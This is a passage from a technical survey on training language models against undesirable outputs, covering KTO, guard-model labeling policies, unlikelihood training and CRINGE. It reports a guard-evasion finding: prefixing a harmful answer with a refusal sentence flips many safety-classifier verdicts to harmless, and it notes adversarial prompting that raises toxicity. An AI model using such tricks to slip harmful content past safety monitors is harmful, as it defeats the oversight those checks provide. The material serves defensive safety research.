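Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether KTO had benefited from having both answers to each prompt. In one, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, so that most undesirable answers no longer had a preferred counterpart. In the other, they kept only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, which cut the training data by 72%. KTO still outperformed DPO in both. The experiments show that KTO can learn without seeing both answers to a prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues also conclude that its data need not come from preferences, but every remaining label still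 came from a comparison.

Similarly, the outcome measures don't show how often a model breaks a particular rule. GPT-4 judged whether the trained model's answer was better than a reference answer, considering helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, and benchmarks tested skills such as mathematics. The results are good evidence that KTO can teach a model which answers people want less, but weak evidence about whether it can teach a model not to give forbidden answers, because neither the training labels nor the tests singled those answers out.

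Ratings are a better starting point because a trainer can choose a threshold and label everything below it as bad. What counts as bad then depends on the threshold. To simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down, so even fairly helpful answers became bad examples. For a safety rule, the trainer would need safety ratings and a threshold at the point where an answer breaks the rule.

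### Guard models and the "Controversial" label

A guard model can label millions of answers cheaply. Its "bad" label means that an answer resembles examples labeled unsafe in the guard's training data, and different guards are trained on data labeled under different policies.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows that a safety classifier's score depends on how strictly the test set defines "unsafe". The report measures each classifier, or guard, by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that the test set labels unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. F1 is high only when both are high. On the Aegis test set of prompts, WildGuard-7B scored 89.4 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 71.5. On OpenAI's moderation test set the order reversed, with WildGuard at 72.1 and Llama Guard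 at 79.5. WildGuard's strictness suits Aegis but leads it to flag too many prompts in OpenAI's set.

The Qwen team gave its safety classifier a third label, "Controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. Few examples with this label existed, so the team had to create them. They split their training data into two halves and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, because changing the ratio shifts the verdict on borderline items. Each pair of classifiers then labeled the half it hadn't seen, and the team marked items as "Controversial" when the two disagreed.

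Users of Qwen3Guard can run it in a strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The team compared both modes of its 4-billion-parameter guard with a version that had no third label:

| Test set | F1 without the label | F1, strict mode | F1, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
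| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Safe RLHF (responses) | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| XSTest (responses) | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |

Switching from strict to loose mode raised the guard's score by 14.7 points on ToxicChat and lowered it by 15.6 on Aegis. Both modes used the same guard and prompts, so the change came entirely from the treatment of borderline items. Much of a guard's apparent error on these tests comes from differences between its policy and the test set's.

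The differences are smaller for responses, which single-output labels judge. The largest in the table is 6.8 points, on Safe RLHF. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets allow borderline prompts because the model may still answer safely, while others block them in advance. The report's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each test set. Someone labeling new data has no existing labels to score the modes against, so they must decide which policy to follow.

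The third label is useful for training a categorical prohibition because a trainer can treat only "Unsafe" answers as forbidden and either leave out the controversial ones or penalize them less. The Qwen team was stricter in one of its experiments, where it used the guard's verdicts as a reward and gave no credit for controversial answers.

Two other projects deal with differences between policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) reviewed samples from several safety test sets under one policy and changed labels that contradicted it. In some of the sets, the labels applied to prompts alone, and in others to a prompt and response together. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard that reads a written question along with the content, such as "Does this content promote violence?", so the person who deploys the guard decides what counts as bad. Its developers found many wrong labels in public safety data. They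 had a second model relabel the data and removed the examples where the two labels differed. That probably removed many mistakes, but it may also have removed hard cases that the second model got wrong.

### Refusal wording as a shortcut

Guards can also learn the wrong cue when each label is correct. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets used to train guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled harmless, and in GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful. The paper attributes this to developers often getting harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training. A guard could therefore do well in training by treating an apology as a sign that an answer is harmless.

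To test this, the researchers took answers known to be harmful and inserted one sentence of refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request," leaving everything else unchanged. For comparison, they inserted sentences without a refusal, such as "The capital of France is Paris." They tried this on nine guards from six families and counted how often a verdict changed from harmful to harmless.

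Adding the refusal to the start of the answer changed WildGuard-7B's verdict on 37.72% of the harmful answers in its own test set. Adding the comparison sentences changed only 0.71%. WildGuard had originally caught 67% of the harmful answers, so a single sentence reversed more than half of its correct detections. More complete refusals changed more verdicts. "I cannot." changed 4.63%, and "I cannot fulfill your request." changed 21.35%.

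Two guards trained on Aegis2 data were much less sensitive to refusal sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 extra safe answers, some of which refuse outright while others explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject. Refusal sentences changed 5.57% and 4.93% of these guards' verdicts, close to the 5.28% and 3.55% for the comparison sentences. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't disclosed their training data, also showed the shortcut, at rates between 6% and 18%.

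Feng and colleagues reduced the effect by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and accuracy on unaltered answers stayed about the same.

A guard with this shortcut would label the poison recipe as good if it began with an apology. Training on that label could make the model more likely to apologize and then give the recipe. *CourtGuard* likewise warns that coarse labels can be wrong when an answer opens with a refusal. Data for a guard should therefore include harmful answers that contain refusals and safe answers that don't.

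### How errors change the mix of labels

Two safety judges can agree on nearly every answer and still disagree about which ones are harmful. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard and a GPT-5.2 judge agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 answers, but harmful answers were so rare that they would have agreed on about 95% by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.65.

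*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard with a DeepSeek judge on 400 answers, and their labels matched on 90.25%. The DeepSeek judge passed 26 of the 62 answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe (42%) and flagged 13 of the 338 that Llama Guard labeled safe (about 4%). Neither model is a perfect standard, but these rates are realistic enough for an example.

Suppose a classifier misses 42% of harmful answers and raises a false alarm on 4% of acceptable ones. If a share b of all answers is harmful, the share of "bad" labels that are correct is

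$$\frac{b\,(1-m)}{b\,(1-m)+(1-b)\,f}$$

where m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. For 100,000 answers, this gives:

| Harmful answers (b) | Labeled bad | Really harmful among these | Labeled good | Harmful among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,540 | 13% | 95,460 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 9,400 | 62% | 90,600 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 31,000 | 94% | 69,000 | 30% |

In the first row, the classifier catches 580 of the 1,000 harmful answers but also flags 3,960 acceptable ones. An exclusion target treats each bad label as certain, so it would forbid about seven acceptable answers for every harmful one. The false alarms probably include answers that resemble violations, such as a warning about which cleaning products not to mix. Training against these answers would make the model less likely to give safe and useful advice.

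Collecting answers to attack prompts raises the share of harmful answers, which makes the bad labels more reliable but the good labels less reliable. In the last row, 30% of the answers labeled good are harmful, and a loss that raises the probability of examples labeled good would reinforce the harmful ones too. A loss that uses only bad examples would avoid this problem.

A second classifier could recheck the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the share of correct bad labels in the first row would rise from 13% to 68%, but only 336 of the 1,000 harmful answers would keep their bad label. Classifiers that rely on the same shortcut won't make independent mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Human reviewers could correct the 4,540 bad labels, but they would still need to sample the answers labeled good, because about four in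 every thousand of those would be harmful.

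## Lowering the probability of chosen tokens with unlikelihood training

The most direct way to use a bad label is to penalize the model for the probability it gives to the labeled words. Unlikelihood training does this one token at a time. Welleck and colleagues used it against repetition, and researchers later tried it on contradictions, insults and private data. Safety rules are harder to teach this way because a safety label covers a whole response, and most of the words in a harmful response are harmless.

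### The loss and its gradient

If there is one negative candidate (a token to avoid) at some step, and the model gives it probability p, the loss at that step is

$$-\ln p_{\text{correct}}-\alpha\ln(1-p)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss on the correct next token, and α sets the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, the penalty is 0.01 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.9. If there are several candidates, the loss sums their penalties.

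To see what the penalty does, take its gradient with respect to the logits. The derivative of the penalty with respect to p is α/(1 − p). Raising the bad token's own logit increases p at a rate of p(1 − p), and raising the logit of another token i decreases p at a rate of p·p_i. Training moves each logit against the gradient, so the penalty pushes the logits by

$$-\alpha p\ \text{ (bad token)},\qquad +\alpha\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,p_i\ \text{ (any other token } i)$$

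The factor 1 − p cancels for the bad token, so the downward push on it is proportional to its probability. The other tokens receive an upward push of the same total size, divided in proportion to their current probabilities.

The prediction loss also acts on every logit. It pushes each token down by that token's own probability and pushes the correct token up by 1. With α = 1, the total push on the bad token is −2p, and the total on every other token is

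$$p_i\left(\frac{p}{1-p}-1\right)$$

plus 1 if the token is the correct one. The bracket is positive when p exceeds 0.5, so all the other tokens then gain. When p is below 0.5, incorrect tokens lose along with the bad one. In this table, the correct token and one other token share the remaining probability equally:

| Probability of the bad token | Push on the bad token | Push on the correct token | Push on the other token |
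|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.80 | +1.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | +0.51 | −0.49 |

The threshold of 0.5 comes from the prediction loss. A stored bad response usually has no correct token to pair with each bad one. In that case, only the penalty applies, and all other tokens gain, whatever the value of p.

Perfect optimization would bring p to zero wherever the training text offers some other token, so the target excludes a token that is always bad in its context. But the penalty pushes less on a token as it becomes rarer. A model that starts a poison recipe in one of every hundred answers still breaks the rule, but the penalty pushes on the recipe's first token only a ninetieth as hard as it would at a probability of 0.9. Gradient ascent instead pushes with strength 1 − p, which is greatest for rare tokens.

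Raising α strengthens the penalty, but Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, report a concern that a very large α may reduce the probability of the correct token. The formula shows one way this can happen. If α is 20 and the bad token has probability 0.25, the correct one 0.01 and a third token 0.74, the correct token's logit gets a push of +1.06 but the third token's gets +4.19, so the correct token becomes less probable.

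### Repetition as the first test

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They had it continue passages by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. On average, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of words) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. One continuation about the languages in a song listed Spanish and Italian several times and then repeated "Portuguese" to the end.

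At each step, token-level unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. This needs no labels, but it penalizes many ordinary words just because they appeared earlier. It also trains only on continuations of human text, whereas a model in use continues its own text, where repetitive loops build up.

The sequence-level version therefore uses the model's own output. The model is given 50 tokens and generates 100 more, and each generated token that belongs to a repeated n-gram becomes a negative candidate. Despite the name, the penalty still applies to one token at a time, and the sequence only determines which tokens are candidates. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,500 updates, using this penalty for about half of them and the model's original loss for the rest.

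Here are the results on test passages. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
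| Sequence-level fine-tuning | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Penalizing all earlier words made the model slightly worse at predicting text, while penalizing actual repeats reduced repetition further without hurting prediction.

Crowdworkers comparing pairs of continuations preferred the model trained with both versions of unlikelihood training to the original model in 82% of cases. They preferred the model trained with only the token-level version in 57% of cases, which was not statistically significant. Welleck and colleagues also compared the combined model with the original using nucleus sampling, a decoding method that draws only from the most probable tokens. Crowdworkers showed no significant preference, but language researchers chose the combined model 83% of the time.

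Repetition is an easy case for this method because a program can find exactly the tokens at fault. Even so, some excess repetition remained.

### Malicious replies and contradictions

Earlier in 2019, *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* had used gradient ascent to train against the content of replies. He and Glass wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that would make a small dialogue model likely to produce them. Each time they found one, they lowered the log-probability of the sentence after that input, alternating with ordinary updates on good data, until the input no longer made the sentence likely.

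On the Ubuntu dataset, the search counted as successful if every word of the sentence was more probable than the model's average for words in real replies. It succeeded for 16.4% of the sentences before training and for none afterwards. For 500 similar sentences left out of training, the rate fell from 12.6% to 2%, and to zero when He and Glass added four paraphrases of each training sentence. On the Switchboard dataset, with a somewhat different criterion, the rate for left-out sentences fell from 27.6% to 13.4%, and to 2.6% with paraphrases. So the training carried over to similar sentences, and more varied bad examples helped. A rate of zero means only that the search found no input that put a sentence above the threshold, so the model could still give a sentence a small probability.

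Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the unlikelihood loss to whole replies. They used pairs of sentences that had been sorted into consistent, neutral and contradictory using human annotations. They treated every token of a contradictory reply as a negative candidate and applied the ordinary loss to consistent and neutral replies.

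Before unlikelihood training, the model assigned contradictions a higher probability than neutral replies, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 36.7. Li and colleagues attribute this to contradictions sharing many words with the sentence they contradict. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of neutral replies only to 39.4. The model ranked the neutral reply above the contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5.

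In one of their examples, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said they did. Good and bad examples that use the same words in different contexts can therefore teach a model to take context into account, rather than just to avoid certain words. However, these tests scored sentences that the researchers supplied and did not count contradictions in the model's own replies.

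### Contrasting a bad token with an alternative

The unlikelihood loss spreads the bad token's lost probability over the whole vocabulary. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, instead contrast each bad token with one alternative, drawn from the model's own most probable tokens at that point. If the logits of the bad token and the alternative are s⁻ and s⁺, the loss is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

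This loss pushes the bad token's logit down and the alternative's logit up by the same amount, p/(p + q), where p is the probability of the bad token and q is that of the alternative. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 the push is only about 0.02, so this loss also weakens when the bad token is much less likely than the alternative.

Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the training in rounds. After each round the model wrote new replies, a classifier labeled them good or bad, and the labeled replies joined the training data. To test safety, they gave a 400-million-parameter dialogue model toxic comments and measured the share of safe replies:

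| Method | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% |

In ordinary conversation, all three trained models matched human replies slightly better than the original did. The 99.9% calls for some caution because the classifier that scored the test had also labeled the replies for the repeated rounds, so the model could have learned to satisfy that particular classifier. CRINGE also did better under a different toxicity scorer, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Some of the safe replies were not very responsive. For example, the model answered one insult by saying it was sorry the user felt that way and asking whether they had any pets.

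CRINGE depends on the model having a good alternative token among its likely predictions, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge. In a poison recipe, the most probable alternatives to one ingredient may be other ingredients, which the loss would then make more likely.

### Unlikelihood during pretraining

The experiments above started with pretrained models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used feedback from the start of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, in which a program had scored each sentence or line. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following a style guide for Python code.

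Unlikelihood training applied the ordinary loss to segments with good scores and the penalty to every token in segments with bad scores. The researchers compared this with several other objectives, including conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and trains on all of them with the ordinary loss. The user then asks for text that follows a "good" marker. A conditionally trained model still learns what bad text looks like, but associates it with the "bad" marker.

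Conditional training gave the best overall balance. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Unlikelihood training also greatly reduced toxicity, but it only slightly affected personal information and code style.

Korbak and colleagues then used another language model to write adversarial prompts over ten rounds, building on the prompts that had worked best. The table gives the average toxicity of the replies to the most successful prompt, and average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task:

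| Pretraining objective | Toxicity under the strongest prompt | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.008 | 68.8 | 72.9 |

On toxicity, unlikelihood training made the model more resistant to attack than any other objective did, but the model lost ability and did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage. Its weaker language ability may account for some of the resistance, since a model that follows a prompt poorly is harder to steer into an insult. On personal information, the unlikelihood model kept its abilities but was the least resistant to attack. The results may differ because insults depend on particular words, while names and numbers also occur in acceptable text.

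No objective came close to ruling out bad output. Under all of them, toxicity and the other faults kept increasing over the ten rounds of attack, with no clear sign of leveling off. Starting feedback early did help. When conditional training was used to avoid personal information, a model that received feedback throughout pretraining was as bad after ten rounds of attack as a model that received it only at the end was after one.

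Later work applied the penalty more selectively. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) added about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining. For toxic sentences, they tried either the unlikelihood penalty or masking, which left the sentences in the text but computed no loss on them. The toxic words still served as context when the model learned to predict the harmless words that followed.

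Models trained with either the penalty or masking produced less toxic text than one trained normally on the same documents, and their internal states made it easier to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. The penalty was more sensitive to labeling errors. Wang and colleagues applied it only to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99, because including less certain cases slightly hurt the model. Even then, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.91 with the penalty and 17.14 with masking, although the two were within 0.01 of each other on general text. Masking is the gentler choice for a model that has seen little toxic text, but it does not directly train a model against behavior it has already learned.

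### When the whole response is at fault

A trainer who has one bad label for the poison recipe could penalize every token in it. Suppose the recipe contains "a cup of" followed by a dangerous ingredient, and the model gives "of" a probability of 0.95 and the ingredient 0.05. Unlikelihood training pushes each token down in proportion to its probability, so it pushes 19 times as hard on "of" as on the ingredient. The loss therefore pushes hardest on the most predictable words in a harmful answer, which are usually the most ordinary ones.

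The damage can spread beyond this recipe because the same parameters also produce "a cup of" in cake recipes. In theory it could stay within the recipe, since the probability of "of" depends on all the text before it. He and Glass saw the damage spread with their gradient-ascent updates, which sometimes made common words from their malicious sentences improbable even in normal conversation.

Unlikelihood training would lower the probability of some harmless words even if it minimized the loss perfectly. Suppose "To" begins 10 of 100 good answers to a prompt and all 50 of the bad answers. With α = 1, the loss is lowest when "To" has probability 10/(100 + 50), or about 6.7%, instead of the 10% it would have from the good answers alone. This penalty on "To" is unnecessary, because training could still reduce the probability of each bad answer to zero by penalizing a later token that no good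 answer contains at that point.

#### Choosing which tokens to blame

He and Glass exempted the most common words in their list, including "you", "I" and "are", from the penalty, along with the marker that ends a sentence. In "I hate you", they penalized only "hate". This works for short insults but helps less with a recipe whose harm comes from combining ordinary product names and quantities.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested a more careful way to choose which words to target when a model must forget some of its training data, in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. In one version, ChatGPT marked the words that carried the unwanted information. In another, a small language model predicted each word from the rest of the sentence, and the words it predicted correctly counted as general. The second version spares the predictable words, which an unlikelihood penalty would push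 down hardest.

Negative preference optimization on the full text reduced a score for the model's remaining usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11. Penalizing only the marked words helped, but the model still lost 74% of its usefulness, and its prediction loss on the general words rose during training even though no penalty applied to them. Zhou and colleagues then added an ordinary prediction loss on the general words and changed the penalty to act only on the logits of the marked ones. Their final method kept over 85% of the usefulness when the model had to forget 1% or 5% of the data, and 70% at 10%. On a larger task with news articles, the model could not answer any questions about the material it was meant to keep until the researchers also added a retain loss on that material.

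Yang and colleagues wanted a dialogue model to use facts supplied with a question without copying them word for word. Penalizing every word of the facts would have discouraged the model from using them at all, so at each step they penalized only the word it was most likely to copy. They multiplied the penalty by cos((1 − p)π) + 1, where p is the model's probability for that word. This weight is 1.95 when p is 0.9 but only 0.0005 when p is 0.01. It suits copying, where an occasional lapse does little harm, but if the goal were to prohibit something, it would remove nearly all the remaining penalty on rare violations.

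*SafeRI* (2026), a method for training models that handle both images and text, avoids penalizing the bad text. It cuts off an unsafe answer just before the first clearly risky token, then adds a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The model learns from the new ending, so harmless words in the discarded part receive no penalty. Someone still has to decide where the risk begins, which may be unclear when each step of an answer looks harmless.

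#### Scoring the whole response

Another approach to the problem is to give the whole response one score and learn which tokens matter from many samples. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) combined the sequence-level penalty with reinforcement learning. The reward for each continuation was 1 minus its share of repeated 4-grams. An update then raised the probability of every token in continuations with above-average rewards and lowered it in the others.

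Training on a bad sample still lowers the probability of its harmless words, but those words become more likely when they appear in a good sample. If an opening leads to good and bad answers in the usual proportions, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel out, while a token that appears only in bad answers keeps becoming less likely. This cancellation requires fresh samples of both kinds, which a stored set of flagged answers does not provide.

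For a small GPT-2 model with greedy decoding, adding the reward reduced repeated 4-grams from 5.6% to between 0.5% and 0.9%, depending on the settings, with little change in perplexity. Lagutin and colleagues found that giving each token its own reward for avoiding repetition worked less well than giving one reward for the whole text. They suggested using a toxicity score as the reward in future work.

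*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also works with whole outputs. It trains a second model to produce undesirable answers, so that training does not depend on the main model producing them by chance. Near the end of training, the second model gave some harmful answers to harmful prompts, while the main model generally avoided answering those prompts and still answered ordinary ones.

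## Training on desirable and undesirable outputs with KTO and binary classifier optimization

KTO gives a whole response one score, so a trainer doesn't have to decide which tokens made it bad. It can also train on stored responses, such as a file of flagged answers. Jung and colleagues designed binary classifier optimization (BCO) for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It uses the same labels as KTO, but its loss has a different shape. Both methods compare a response's log-ratio with a baseline that moves during training, which limits what the model can learn from a "bad" label.

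### From a label to a loss

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes such as gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome already is from that point. Losses also matter more than equal gains, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the median person weighs them 2.25 times as heavily.

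Ethayarajh and colleagues put the log-ratio, written r here, in the place of money. They subtract a baseline, z₀, and pass the difference through the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. (Kahneman and Tversky's original formula made training numerically unstable.) The value of a response y is

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

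and the loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U to match the label. These two weights set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. For an undesirable example with λ_U = 1, the loss simplifies to σ(β(r − z₀)). It is close to 1 when the response has become much more likely relative to the baseline, and close to 0 when it has become much less likely.

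The poison request from the first example shows the formula at work. Its log-ratios were +0.69, 0 and −1.10, and the KL divergence, which serves as the baseline, was 0.17. With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1:

| Response | Label | Log-ratio minus baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | desirable | +0.53 | 0.487 |
| Curt refusal | desirable | −0.17 | 0.504 |
| Recipe | undesirable | −1.27 | 0.468 |

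All three losses were 0.5 before training. The refusal's loss has gone up slightly although its probability has not changed, because the baseline has risen above it.

### A baseline that moves

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean drawing many responses from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch instead. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, so that a question about poison might come with an answer about train times, and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

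$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

The last prompt gets the first response. Correctly matched pairs would give a worse estimate, because people often picked the responses in them as clear examples of good or bad output, and their log-ratios are unusually large. The estimate is still biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

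Suppose four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 2, 6, −1 and 5, so the baseline is their mean, 3. An undesirable response with a log-ratio of 1 is below this baseline, and its loss is 0.45, down from 0.5 at the start of training, even though the policy is now 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to produce it. The loss therefore depends on how the response's log-ratio compares with a baseline that reflects how far the policy has moved, rather than with a fixed level such as zero.

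Training treats the baseline z₀ as a constant, so it affects only the strength of each training step. The gradient always lowers the probability of an undesirable response, whatever the value of z₀. The baseline prevents the policy from improving the loss by raising the log-ratios of all responses together. Such a change raises the baseline too, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good responses.

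A trainer who has already fine-tuned the model on the same desirable examples can set z₀ to zero, because the estimate of z₀ soon approaches zero anyway. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary in other cases.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different baseline, the mean log-ratio over the correctly matched examples in the batch, so each label is relative to the rest of its batch. The log-ratios are approximate because diffusion language models refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing one token after another, which makes exact values impractical to compute. In a batch of bad examples whose log-ratios had all fallen to −40, the baseline would also be −40, and every example would get the full push again. KTO's own baseline cannot go below zero, so KTO would barely push those examples.

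### How hard KTO pushes on a bad example

Write z for the log-ratio minus the baseline. The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ), so the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-probability of an undesirable response is

$$\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

This is the strength with which training pushes the response down. It peaks at λ_U β/4 when z is zero and falls off equally on both sides:

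| Distance from the baseline, either side | Push as a share of its peak (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 80 | 0.1% |

A distance of 40 is plausible for a long answer. A 200-token response reaches it if each token becomes about 22% more probable.

Proposition 4.1 in the KTO paper states the general result that an example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as z goes to plus or minus infinity, provided the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. For a bad response far below the baseline, this avoids unnecessary updates, since the policy has already become less likely to give it. But training also nearly ignores a bad response far above the baseline, which the policy has come to favor strongly.

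"Favor" has a narrow meaning here, because the neglected responses are ones to which the reference model assigned low probability and which training has made more likely. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every example gets the full push. This includes a recipe that the reference model already produces 99% of the time, whose log-ratio can never exceed ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

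A rising baseline can also weaken the push on a bad response that the policy has learned nothing about. If the policy has changed so much that z₀ is 40, a bad response with a log-ratio of zero gets only 7% of the peak push.

#### Mislabeled data and rare violations

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the neglect may be "a blessing in disguise", because human feedback is noisy and a label that conflicts sharply with everything else the policy has learned may be wrong. Their example is a desirable response with a very negative log-ratio, and the same reasoning applies to an undesirable one with a very positive log-ratio. They concede that KTO may also skip examples that are hard to learn but necessary.

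This defense is weaker for rare, severe violations. Suppose the data contain thousands of good chemistry answers and a handful of flagged poison recipes. The good answers teach the model to give exact quantities and clear steps, which could make the recipes more likely too. The loss would then give the flagged recipes less weight because they are exceptions to the general pattern, even though they were flagged to teach the model those exceptions.

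Wrongly ignoring a safety label also does more harm than wrongly following one. Suppose nine in ten labels that conflict this strongly with the rest of the data are mistakes. A trainer who only wants to be right as often as possible should ignore them all. But if leaving a real recipe in place is 100 times as bad as suppressing a harmless answer, ignoring ten such labels does 100 units of harm and following them does 9. KTO's tendency to discount such labels suits questions of taste, where the two mistakes are about equally bad.

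Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce underfitting. With β = 0.01, the push at a distance of 40 is 96% of its peak, but the peak is only a tenth as high, so the push is about 1.4 times as strong as before. Raising λ_U to 14 would bring the push at that distance up to the old peak, but would also multiply the push on every other undesirable example by 14. A more targeted fix is to sort the undesirable examples by log-ratio after training and have people review the highest ones. Some will be labeling errors, and the rest will be violations that training failed to suppress.

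### What a value registers that a preference does not

In the earlier example of two harmful answers, scores of −3 and −5 predicted the same choice as scores of 5 and 3. Theorem 4.2 in the KTO paper shows that reward functions like these, which differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, can give different distributions of values if the baseline stays fixed. With a baseline of zero and β = 1, the first pair of scores gives values of 0.05 and 0.01, which describe someone who finds both answers dreadful. The second pair gives 0.99 and 0.95, which describe someone who is happy with either answer.

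Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why KTO had a bigger lead over DPO with human judges than with GPT-4. The theorem is a reason to label each answer when training a model to follow a prohibition, but it does not show that a model trained with KTO retains the information in those labels. Both reward functions have the same optimal policy under the usual KL-penalized objective. No policy can raise the log-ratio of every response to a prompt by the same amount, because the probabilities must sum to one. The theorem also assumes a fixed baseline, whereas KTO's baseline changes during training.

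KTO does have a clear rule for labels that contradict each other. If a share q of the labels on some response are bad, the direction of the push depends only on the sign of

$$\lambda_U\,q-\lambda_D\,(1-q)$$

With equal weights, KTO therefore keeps pushing a response in the direction that most of its labels favor, with decreasing force. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that following the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. Changing the weights can change the threshold, though. With λ_U = 9 and λ_D = 1, KTO pushes a response down whenever more than 10% of its labels are bad, which might suit a rule where one serious objection in ten should be enough.

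DPO handles the same conflict less well in one case that resembles a jailbreak. Suppose people prefer a refusal to the recipe 60% of the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the refusal rather than the recipe by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the jailbreak made the recipe 100 times as likely as the refusal under the reference model, the optimal policy still gives the recipe more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update, with equal weights, always shifts probability toward the answer the majority prefers. This does not guarantee that the refusal becomes more likely than the recipe before the updates become negligible.

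### How KTO compares with DPO

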